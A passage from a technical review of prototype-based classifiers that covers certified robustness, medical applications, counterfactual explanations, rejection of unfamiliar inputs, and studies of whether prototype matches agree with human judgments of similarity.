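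Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved this for a broad class of distances. The guarantee takes almost no extra computing once the model has classified an input. They compare it with a random-sampling method for neural networks that takes 15 seconds to certify one small colour photograph, while GLVQ certifies the whole test set of 10,000 in the same time.

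The triangle inequality often gives too small a radius. In the example, the radius of 0.5 is exact if the input lies directly between the two prototypes, which are then 3 apart. If both prototypes lie in the same direction from the input, they are 1 apart, and the boundary halfway between them is 1.5 from the input, so the true radius is 1.5.

Voráček and Hein calculated the exact radius from the position of the boundary. They considered changes to MNIST digits of size up to 1.58, roughly the effect of turning two and a half pixels from black to white. For one GLVQ model, the simple bound certified 34.4% of the test digits, while the exact calculation certified 67.1%. A model they trained to have large safe radii certified 73.0%, compared with 62.8% for the best neural network in their comparison whose guarantee did not rely on random sampling.

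Storing prototypes does not by itself make a classifier robust. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann also tested a variant that adds up evidence from all the prototypes and trains them to give accurate class probabilities. It classified 98.3% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, and GLVQ 96.3%. But when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the variant got every digit wrong, while GLVQ got about 16% wrong.

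A small safe radius can also flag doubtful cases. If GLVQ rejected digits with a radius below 0.3, it would leave about 20% of ordinary test digits unclassified. Most of the 9s among them were close to a prototype of a 4, a confusion people would recognise.

With a relevance matrix, the guarantee applies to the learned distance. If a feature has a weight of 100, a learned distance of 0.5 corresponds to a change of only 0.05 in that feature. A model can therefore have a large safe radius under the learned distance and still be sensitive to small changes in one feature.

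### Detecting adrenal cancer

Medical scans often reveal unexpected growths on the adrenal glands. Most are harmless adenomas, but a few are carcinomas, and doctors struggle to tell the two apart by size or appearance. Arlt, Biehl and colleagues (2011), in *Urine steroid metabolomics as a biomarker tool for detecting malignancy in adrenal tumors*, measured 32 steroids in urine from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. They trained an LVQ classifier with a relevance matrix on these measurements.

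The classifier correctly identified 90% of the carcinomas and 90% of the adenomas. The researchers then used the relevance matrix to select the nine most useful steroids, and the classifier correctly identified 88% of each group using only these. The steroid profiles also showed a pattern that specialists could interpret, in which carcinomas mainly produced steroids from the early stages of hormone production, as if the process had not finished.

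The small drop from 90% to 88% means the other 23 steroids add little once the nine are known. They may still be related to cancer, because steroids from the same chemical pathway tend to rise and fall together, and the matrix may have given a high weight to just one of several near-equivalents.

Saralajew and colleagues cite a larger follow-up, the EURINE-ACT study by Bancos and colleagues (2020), as an application of interpretable LVQ. It covered 2,017 patients with newly discovered adrenal growths, of whom 98 had carcinomas. About 35% of the patients whom the steroid test classed as high-risk had carcinoma, compared with 76% of those who also had a large tumour and a suspicious scan. The test is therefore more useful combined with existing tests than on its own. Both studies measured the test's accuracy, but neither examined whether seeing the prototypes or relevances improved doctors'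 decisions.

### What would have changed the answer

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result. For the leaf of 6 by 5, with equal weights, the model's answer changes from A to B if the leaf is just over a third of a centimetre longer. If only the width changes, it has to change by more than one centimetre. The user can see from this that the decision was more sensitive to length than to width, and anyone can check it by putting the altered measurements into the model.

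Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, use the nearest-prototype rule to find such changes efficiently. For each prototype of the desired class, their method finds the smallest change that makes that prototype the nearest, then picks the smallest of these changes. If all prototypes share one distance formula, the boundaries between them are flat and standard optimization methods find the exact answer, but if each prototype has its own relevance matrix, the boundaries are curved and the method can only approximate it.

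They tested it on tumour, digit and house-price data against two general-purpose search methods. In every comparison, it produced counterfactuals closer to the original inputs, and it ran 1.5 to 158 times faster. For models with several relevance matrices, the general-purpose methods failed to find any counterfactual in 5% to 60% of cases.

A counterfactual can be faithful to the model and still make no sense. One of Artelt and Hammer's models predicts whether a house costs at least $160,000. It classified one house with 1,588 square feet of living space as expensive. To move the house to the cheaper group, the counterfactual reduced the ground floor from 1,120 to 366 square feet, enlarged the upper floor from 468 to 1,824, and increased the living space to 2,225.

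Artelt and Hammer then required the upper floor to be no larger than the ground floor. The new counterfactual had two floors of 1,454 square feet each but a living space of 3,125 square feet, more than the two floors combined. It also implied that a house almost twice as large would be worth less. They call this version "plausible", but a homeowner could not use it as advice. It is useful mainly because it exposes a fault in the model.

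With many features, very small changes can switch the class if the counterfactual ignores how features normally vary together. Artelt and Hammer therefore compressed the tumour data to 5 features and the digits to 10 before searching for counterfactuals.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, address the opposite question of which features were sufficient for the result. They look for a small set of features that keeps the class the same when all the others are set to a neutral value. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a late repayment and a second credit card were enough for the rejection, whereas a counterfactual would give the income needed for approval.

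LVQ labels every input, even one so strange that it would be better left unclassified, because one prototype is always nearest. Expanding the squared distance gives |x|² − 2x·w + |w|², and |x|² doesn't affect which prototype is nearest because it is the same for all of them. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) shows that, with one prototype per class, the comparison is equivalent to a layer of ordinary linear units. Each class's region can then extend indefinitely, so a leaf of 50 by 40 centimetres is classified as species B.

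In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) describe rules for rejecting such inputs. One rule scores an input by dividing the difference between the two squared distances by their sum, much like the GLVQ cost. The leaf of 6 by 5 scores 0.33 and the giant leaf 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would accept the first and reject the second. The score is low both near a boundary and far from all the prototypes. They also compute counterfactuals for rejected inputs, which show what would have to change for the model to accept them.

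### Why pixel distances fail

LVQ works best when each feature has a meaning of its own, such as a steroid level. Pixel-by-pixel distances between images often don't match how similar the images look to people. If a black image contains a vertical white line one pixel wide and 28 pixels high, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 56 pixels, a distance of about 7.5. Deleting the line changes only 28 pixels, a distance of about 5.3, so the original is closer to a blank image than to the shifted copy.

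The effect on accuracy is large. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann's GLVQ model classified only 48.6% of images correctly with 128 prototypes per class. They then used a *tangent distance*, which replaces each prototype with a family of variations around it and measures the distance to the closest one. With one such family per class, accuracy was 59.5%. But each prototype then stands for a range of images, so a single picture no longer explains the match.

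Size is another obstacle, because a prototype stored as an image needs one number for every pixel and colour. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours needs about 150,000 numbers. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so one prototype per class takes about 150 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the whole of ResNet-50, a widely used deep network. One prototype would also be a poor summary of a class whose members appear in many poses and settings.

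Designers can avoid both problems by measuring distances in an encoder's latent space, but the guaranteed safe radius then holds only in that space, and an encoder can turn a tiny change in an image into a large change there. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that if the encoder stretches distances from an input by at most a factor L, dividing the latent radius by L gives a safe radius for the image. For example, a latent radius of 0.5 and a factor of 10 give a safe radius of 0.05 for the image.

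They train the encoder to limit this stretching by adding random noise to the training images and penalizing large changes in the latent vectors. On MNIST, their model kept about 53% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2, while models without the limit almost completely failed. The training only checks random samples of noise, so the true stretching factor may be higher than intended, and the measured robustness is not guaranteed.

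## Prototypes inside deep networks

Prototype networks are far more accurate when they measure distances in an encoder's latent space instead of in pixel space. On MNIST, GLVQ with two prototypes per digit classified 80.5% of images correctly. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reached 99.22% with 15 prototypes for all ten digits, because its network compared images in latent space. An encoder can learn that a digit shifted by one pixel is the same digit. But each prototype is then a list of numbers instead of an image, so the designer needs a way to turn it back into a picture.

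### Drawing prototypes with a decoder

Li and colleagues' encoder compresses the 784 pixels of a digit image into a latent vector of 40 numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from that vector. The prototypes are points in the same 40-dimensional space, so the decoder can draw them too. To classify an image, the network computes the squared distance from the image's latent vector to each prototype. The score for each digit is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by a learned weight.

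Training minimizes four loss terms together: the classification error, the error in rebuilding images, the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, and the distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues tested the last two terms on computer-generated pictures of cars and found that without the third, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. When they left out the fourth, some prototypes were much alike and parts of the data were unrepresented.

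Adding prototypes hardly reduced accuracy. An ordinary network of similar design got 99.23% on MNIST. On the cars, where the task was to identify the viewing angle, the prototype network got 93.5% and a version without prototypes got 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154.

The units in this network output the squared distance, which grows as the input moves away, so they are not local. The weight linking a prototype to its own digit is therefore usually strongly negative. The prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for class 8, so an image far from it loses most of its score for 8. The network reaches its answer largely by lowering the scores of the other digits. One prototype looks like a 2 but has a more negative weight for 7 (−4.82) and for 8 (−4.14) than for 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues suggest that it resembles a 7 with its tail hidden and an 8 with its ends joined.

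A decoded picture can show what the model ignores. All the car prototypes came out in the same average colour, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that colour does not matter for judging the car's angle. Prototypes of clothes lost details such as stripes and collars. But the decoder is itself a trained network, so it may leave out details that the model uses. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs.

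### How ProtoPNet scores an image

Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole ones. Their network, ProtoPNet, classifies a photograph of a bird in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a latent vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The network computes the squared distance d² from each of these 49 vectors to each prototype. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, that makes 98,000 distances.
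3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score on the map, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph.
5. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

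The score climbs steeply near the prototype. If ε is 0.0001, it is 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, 2.40 at 0.1, 4.61 at 0.01, and 9.21 for a perfect match.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. With the same ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A reader can check the arithmetic from these distances to the final class, but cannot tell by eye why the encoder placed the Brewer's sparrow prototype about four times as far away as the clay-coloured sparrow prototype.

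### Training and projection

ProtoPNet's training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together while the linear layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. Besides the classification error, this stage uses two costs:

- The *cluster cost* is the squared distance between an image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own species. Training reduces it. One patch close to one prototype is enough, so an image need not match all ten.
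- The *separation cost* concerns the nearest prototype of any other species. Training increases that distance.

The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector of a patch from a training image of the same species. The third refits the linear layer while the encoder and prototypes stay fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and other species towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning of the form "this is species B because it does not look like species A". Designers can repeat the cycle, but further changes to the encoder alter the vectors of the training patches, so they must then project the prototypes again.

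Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. On images cropped to the bird, its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%, depending on the encoder. The same encoders without prototypes scored between 74.6% and 82.3%. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two of the six encoders and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate with the others.

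Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. On uncropped photographs, three networks with accuracies between 72.7% and 75.7% reached 80.8% when combined. But a combined model has 30 prototypes per species, so a full explanation of one species' score is three times as long.

### What projection guarantees

After projection, each prototype equals the latent vector of a real patch, so the statement "this part of the image is close to that patch" is true of the vectors. The viewer also sees a real photograph instead of an image generated by a decoder.

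Projection does not guarantee that the vector encodes what a person sees in the patch. If a patch shows a red eye against green leaves, the encoder may have kept the green and discarded the eye, but the displayed photograph still shows both. The decoder's pictures did reveal this kind of loss, because they showed cars without their colours. Prototypes can also be projected onto patches of unrelated photographs. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) gave a bird classifier prototypes cut from pictures of cars, and it still recognised most of the birds. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that even prototypes from suitable photographs are often hard to identify when shown without their surroundings.

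Projection moves the prototypes, so it could also change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it cannot. For an image that the network classifies correctly, and some number δ between 0 and 1, the theorem makes four assumptions:

- The image patch nearest to each prototype is the same before and after projection.
- Prototypes move only a little compared with their distance from that patch. If δ is 0.5, prototypes of the correct species can move by up to 22% of that distance, and the others by slightly less than 18%. The image must also have a patch within √(1 − δ), or 0.71, of every prototype of the correct species.
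- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m.
- The linear layer has weights of 1 between prototypes and their own species and 0 elsewhere.

The correct species' score can then fall by at most m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other score can rise by more than that. The prediction therefore stays the same if the top two scores were at least twice that amount apart.

The theorem covers few cases in practice. With ten prototypes per species and δ at 0.5, the scores must be at least 16.2 apart. Even if the prototypes barely move, the required gap is still more than 20 × log 2, or 13.9, because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2. A softmax turns a gap of 13.9 into odds of about a million to one. An image of a bird with hidden feet may also violate the second assumption if one prototype shows feet. The fourth assumption doesn't hold at the first projection, when the weights to other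 species are still −0.5. Projection may still leave many predictions unchanged, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

### An RBF network behind an encoder

Saralajew and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's last stages form a radial basis function network. The prototypes are the centres, the logarithmic score is the function of distance φ, and the linear layer holds the output weights. ProtoPNet adds only a maximum over positions, so each unit responds to the nearest of 49 vectors instead of to a single input. Distant centres can therefore again together outweigh the nearest one, and here nobody can measure the distances by hand.

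A review of more than a dozen designs found that almost all those descended from ProtoPNet end in a prototype network, with various limits on the weights. The oldest design is LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten characters, whose final layer compared its input with a stored model of each class. According to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), researchers soon gave up on these layers because the centres were unstable and the units often provided too little signal for training.

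Saralajew and colleagues had a similar problem and could not reliably train exponential units on top of a deep encoder. ProtoPNet's score falls more slowly with distance, which leaves more signal for distant inputs. At a distance of 10, the score is about 0.01, while the activation of a Gaussian unit of width 1 is about 10⁻²².

### From distances to directions

Some later designs kept the distances and changed how the network combines them. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) replaces the linear layer with a decision tree, called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and the strength of its match determines how much weight each branch gets. The tree needed about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and was more accurate on the birds. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine designs on the same encoder. ProtoTree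 got 82.2% on birds but only 17.5% on flowers, where the encoder with an ordinary output layer got 95.6%.

A larger change replaced distance with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, or with the cosine, which divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths. The three measures give quite different results for the leaf prototype at 5 by 4 centimetres.

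| Leaf (length, width) | Distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 0 | 41 | 1.00 |
| (9, 1) | 5 | 49 | 0.85 |
| (15, 12) | 12.8 | 123 | 1.00 |

With the dot product, the other two leaves both score higher than an exact copy of the prototype, so the unit is ordinary rather than local. The cosine ignores the vectors' size and compares only their proportions, so a cosine unit is local in direction. If all vectors have length 1, it ranks them exactly as distance does, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

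Accuracy is one reason for the change. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) call cosine similarity the main factor behind the best recent results, citing work on a design called ProtoPNeXt. In Carretero and colleagues' comparison on birds, ProtoPNet reached 79.2% accuracy, the encoder with an ordinary output layer 84.2%, and TesNet, which uses dot products, 84.6%. TesNet also forces its prototypes to point in different directions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the similarity measure.

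ProtoViT, from *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), uses cosine similarity but keeps projection. Its encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and updates each patch's vector using the others. A prototype can consist of up to four small patches, and the network sums their cosine similarities for a score between −4 and 4.

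In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) abandoned projection. They objected that a single prototype in earlier networks could represent several different things, and trained their prototypes to respond similarly to altered versions of the same image. A PIP-Net prototype is a set of learned weights. After training, the designer illustrates it with the training patches that score highest on it.

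Chen and colleagues had already criticised this practice in other networks, arguing that such pictures are not used in the computation and may misrepresent it. However, ten high-scoring patches can show a viewer that a unit responds to both beaks and twigs, which a single projected patch would hide.

PIP-Net also passes its scores through a softmax at each position, so raising one prototype's score lowers the others'. Suppose there are three prototypes and a patch has dot products of 10, 5 and 5 with them. The first prototype gets a score of 0.987. A patch with dot products of 0, −5 and −5 gives it the same score, although the match is much weaker, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the dot products.

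Several 2026 designs leave the encoder untouched. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) learn a set of prototypes on top of a frozen encoder. They assign each latent vector to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity, and training pulls that prototype towards the vector. They describe the prototypes as grounded in the training data, but this guarantees less than projection does, because a prototype pulled towards many patches ends up near their average and may not match any of them.

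*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which applies prototypes to images of the digestive tract, argues for freezing the encoder because if it trains together with the prototypes, nobody can tell whether good results come from the prototypes or from changes to the encoder. Carretero and colleagues reply that a frozen encoder limits the prototypes to the features it has already learned.

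Their own design, OPAL, instead freezes the prototypes. Before training, it gives each class five coordinate axes of the latent space, so 200 bird species use 1,000 axes. The encoder then learns to make different parts of a bird produce high values on its species' axes. This removes projection and all the additional loss terms from training, and accuracy on the birds is 85.6%, the highest of any design in the comparison. But an axis chosen before training is not an example of anything. Its meaning comes entirely from the encoder, and the patches that OPAL displays are again the ones that score highest.

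### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Saralajew and colleagues use the proof that RBF networks have low confidence far from their centres to explain why several deep prototype networks have done well at rejecting unfamiliar images. This works only if the encoder puts such images far from the prototypes.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this with a network called DUQ, which has one centre per class that follows the average latent vector of that class during training. DUQ assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as its measure of uncertainty. They trained DUQ on one set of images, then mixed in images from another set and measured how well its certainty separated the two. The score is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher certainty than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

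| Training images / unfamiliar images | Ordinary softmax network | DUQ without penalty | DUQ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes / handwritten digits | 0.843 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs / house numbers | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.927 |

On the clothing images, local units alone brought a large improvement. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they did worse than an ordinary network until van Amersfoort and colleagues added a penalty to the encoder's training. They attribute this to *feature collapse*, in which the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same latent vectors as familiar ones. Images within a CIFAR-10 class vary a lot, so training puts more pressure on the encoder to map very different images close to one centre. ProtoPNet's cluster cost may encourage something similar.

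The penalty measures how quickly the units' summed output changes as the pixels change, and discourages both fast and slow change. In a two-dimensional test, limiting only fast change, as Khan and colleagues do for robustness, left the model certain in some regions far from the data. That limit also allows the encoder to collapse, giving every image the same vector, because such an encoder never stretches distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their own penalty doesn't mathematically rule out collapse and that they cannot fully explain why it works. The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one percentage point.

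Some loss of accuracy is expected, because a classifier benefits from ignoring whatever does not affect the class. In one of their examples, the class depends only on the first of two features. An encoder that discards the second feature gives the input (1, 1000) the same vector as (1, 0), even if that feature was always close to zero in training. The model should flag the input if the second feature is a medical measurement, but is right to ignore the feature if it is the temperature on a distant planet, and which case applies cannot be determined from the training labels.

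*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) states the requirement as two limits on how much the encoder may stretch or shrink distances. If it can shrink them at most tenfold, two images that are 5 apart in pixel space stay at least 0.5 apart in latent space. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, so the limit on shrinking also forces the encoder to preserve some differences that people would ignore. The software library *probly* (2026) includes DUQ and a later method that measures how typical a latent vector is of the training data. Both still constrain the encoder.

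PIP-Net is trained without any such constraint, and its similarity scores are not based on distance, so the RBF proof does not apply to it. Its design does offer a way to reject inputs, because the weights are never negative and an image in which no prototype scores highly therefore gets a low total for every class. The AIX Group states on its website that the network "can abstain from decisions for unfamiliar data", and Saralajew and colleagues call its published results on such abstention remarkable.

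Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce those results. They trained PIP-Net to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal, then tested the models on photographs of birds. On average, the models accepted about 65% of the photographs as familiar medical images, even with thresholds more favourable than the one Nauta and colleagues proposed. The models also never abstained in the intended way.

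Baniecki and Biecek report this briefly in a paper mainly about attacks. They do not give separate figures for each model or identify the cause. The softmax may contribute, because it can give a skin prototype a score close to 1 when a bird's wing matches that prototype slightly better than the others, even if the wing matches all of them poorly.

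## Whether the model's similarity matches what people see

A similarity score measures how close two latent vectors are, but a viewer who sees two image patches side by side will take it to measure how alike the patches look. That reading is correct only if the encoder puts patches close together when people find them alike and far apart when they don't. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if both conditions hold, and they looked for violations of each. A violation is a *prototype–input mismatch*, in which the model gives a high score to patches that look different to people or a low score to patches that look the same.

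### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three different encoders on the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs. For a test image that the network classified correctly, they chose a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. Then they searched for a change to the pixels that would lower the prototype's similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The search took 40 steps and changed only the pixels relevant to those two places. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, which is too little for people to notice.

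In the main example, the head prototype came to match the stomach with a higher score than it had given the head. The network still classified the altered images correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the change.

The new explanation is faithful, because the vector at the stomach is close to the prototype. But a user who sees only a picture of a head would misdescribe the prototype, because its region of latent space contains both heads of this species and stomachs with a faint pattern added.

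A few striking pictures could be exceptions, so Hoffmann and colleagues also ran the search on 200 correctly classified images, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. It succeeded on 99.5% of the images with one encoder and 93.0% with another. This criterion is lenient, because an image counts as a success if any one of the five matches moves elsewhere in the image, even right beside its old place. The result shows that matches are easy to move, but not that a match on a head usually moves to a stomach.

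A more serious objection is that nobody encounters such noise by accident. Researchers already knew that specially designed noise can make deep networks misclassify images, and Hoffmann and colleagues call their own result "not overly surprising". It matters most when someone has a motive to change an explanation without changing the prediction.

### JPEG compression as a hidden cue

Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces that people barely notice. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20% quality. A similar difference between classes could arise by chance, without an attacker, if a designer collected the photographs of different classes from different sources.

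After training, they found the highest-scoring prototype for each compressed test image from those 100 species, then ran the network on the clean version of the same photograph. In their examples, that prototype's score dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost identical. The order of the prototypes also changed, so the scores had not all dropped by the same amount.

The accuracy figures show how much the networks relied on the compression. The first results column gives the percentage of correct predictions when the test images of the 100 species were compressed, as in training, and the second gives the percentage when all test images were clean.

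| Encoder | Compressed as in training | All clean |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The images of the other 100 species are the same in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the species with compressed training images. If the networks were at first about equally accurate on both halves, their accuracy on those species fell from around 80% to between 9% and 18%. The networks had evidently learned to associate compression traces with certain species.

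Here the explanation is unfaithful as well as confusing. The prediction depended on the compression, but the display showed a bird part next to a similar bird part, so no user could have learned about the compression from it. A user would want an explanation to expose a misleading cue like this, even if the encoder did nothing wrong in using it, since compression really did predict the species in the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues add that people easily spot an absurd match on a bird but may not on a medical scan.

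They tested a remedy for each problem. For the designed noise, they used adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Images where the match could be moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

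This made matches much harder to move, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the search still succeeded on roughly three images in ten.

The remedy for compression reduced accuracy far less. Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image, whatever its species, a 50% chance of being compressed, so that compression no longer helped predict the species. Accuracy on clean images was then between 76.3% and 77.7%, at most two points below that of networks trained without compression. The prototypes' scores also became steadier, though not completely steady. But this approach only addresses cues that a designer has thought of beforehand, so random compression doesn't correct for differences in lighting or scanner make.

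### Asking people to judge the matches

These experiments show that mismatches can occur, but not how often they occur on ordinary images. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied that question in *HIVE* with 950 participants, recruited online for 19 studies of 50 people each. The studies covered four kinds of visual explanation, two of them from the prototype networks ProtoPNet and the tree-shaped ProtoTree. For these two, participants saw regions of a bird photograph next to the prototypes the model had matched them to, and rated how similar they looked.

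For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People were hardly more likely to find a match good when the model scored it highly than when the model scored it low.

ProtoPNet's scores can't be compared across images, so Kim and colleagues compared people's ratings with the model's ranking of the prototypes. Agreement should give a negative correlation, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match. They found correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values are consistent with a calculation on only ten points, probably one for each rank, and with ten points even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant. The ProtoPNet result is therefore compatible with moderate agreement between people and the model, and it is much weaker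 evidence of a gap than the ProtoTree result.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people recognise wrong predictions. In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the incorrect ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%.

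In the *distinction* task, participants saw explanations for four species, with the names hidden, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On images that the models had classified correctly, participants picked the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. They scored 71.2% with Grad-CAM, which adds a heatmap to an ordinary network after training.

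The low ProtoTree score seems to come from difficulty in judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph, not from confusion about decision trees. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly on a simple tree that Kim and colleagues gave them for practice.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy were 6.2% higher for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

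### A second study with a different design

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE covers only two prototype networks and one set of images. They argue that its rating scales are unreliable because people disagree about what each level means. They also object that HIVE marks regions with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the prototype did not respond to, and that it hides the similarity scores the model uses to decide.

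Their own study covers six prototype networks and three image sets: birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Participants had to pass a qualification test. They compared two items at a time instead of rating one, and could answer "Both" or "None". Outlines around the strongest part of each match replaced the rectangles.

In three tasks, participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of its subject, judged whether a prototype and its matched region showed the same thing, and guessed which class the model had predicted. The table gives the percentage of prototypes they found acceptable, matches they found similar, and predictions they guessed correctly.

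| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match similar | Prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Even the best network scored below 50% on similarity. People almost always accepted TesNet's prototypes when they saw them alone, but most of its matches did not convince them. Clear prototypes are therefore a poor guide to whether the comparisons will make sense.

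The similarity figures may be somewhat too low because the instructions asked for the "conceptually closer" pair, so participants could pass over a reasonable match for a better one shown beside it. But if they had always picked exactly one pair, the average would have been 50%. It was about 36%, so they answered "None" much more often than "Both".

The study also lacks an upper reference point, such as the score for two patches that an expert chose because they show the same feature. It does include one method from outside the prototype literature, ACE, which groups image patches by their latent vectors in an ordinary trained network. People found two patches from the same ACE group similar only 30.6% of the time. The gap between latent and visible similarity may therefore come from deep encoders in general rather than from how prototype networks train them.

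Participants could guess ProtoPNet's prediction without looking at the pictures, so their high scores on this task don't mean that most of its matches made sense to them. They saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes, each with its relative score and a number standing for its class, and could pick the number that came up most often or scored highest. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which those ten prototypes alone were enough to produce the model's prediction. In ProtoPool, one prototype can serve several classes, which makes counting by class harder, and the score fell to 48.8%.

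So the score of 96.0% shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic once they have the similarity scores. It doesn't measure whether they could have arrived at those similarity scores themselves. The findings of HIVE and of Davoodi and colleagues agree on that question, though the two studies used different tasks and marked the regions in different ways.

### Showing several patches for each prototype

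Some matches may look wrong only because a single picture doesn't show which of its properties matters. One ProtoPNet prototype shows the red throat of a male ruby-throated hummingbird, so a viewer would assume that it stands for red throats. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, trained a network that shows several patches for each prototype. The patches for a similar prototype suggested a broader pattern, in which a grey head changes to a white breast and the throat can be either red or grey.

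Their method, ProtoConcepts, represents each prototype as a ball in latent space instead of a single point. All vectors inside the ball get the same similarity score, so any training patch inside it illustrates the prototype equally well, and the network needs no projection step. Training pulls patches towards several prototypes of their class at once, so that most balls contain more than one patch, and it penalises large radii to keep the patches in each ball alike.

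The radius needs careful tuning. In one network with 202 prototypes, an initial radius of 4.0 left only about 61 balls containing any training patches. Removing the empty balls lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, about 188 balls contained patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. If the radius is too large, a ball contains patches that have little in common, and showing more of them does not help.

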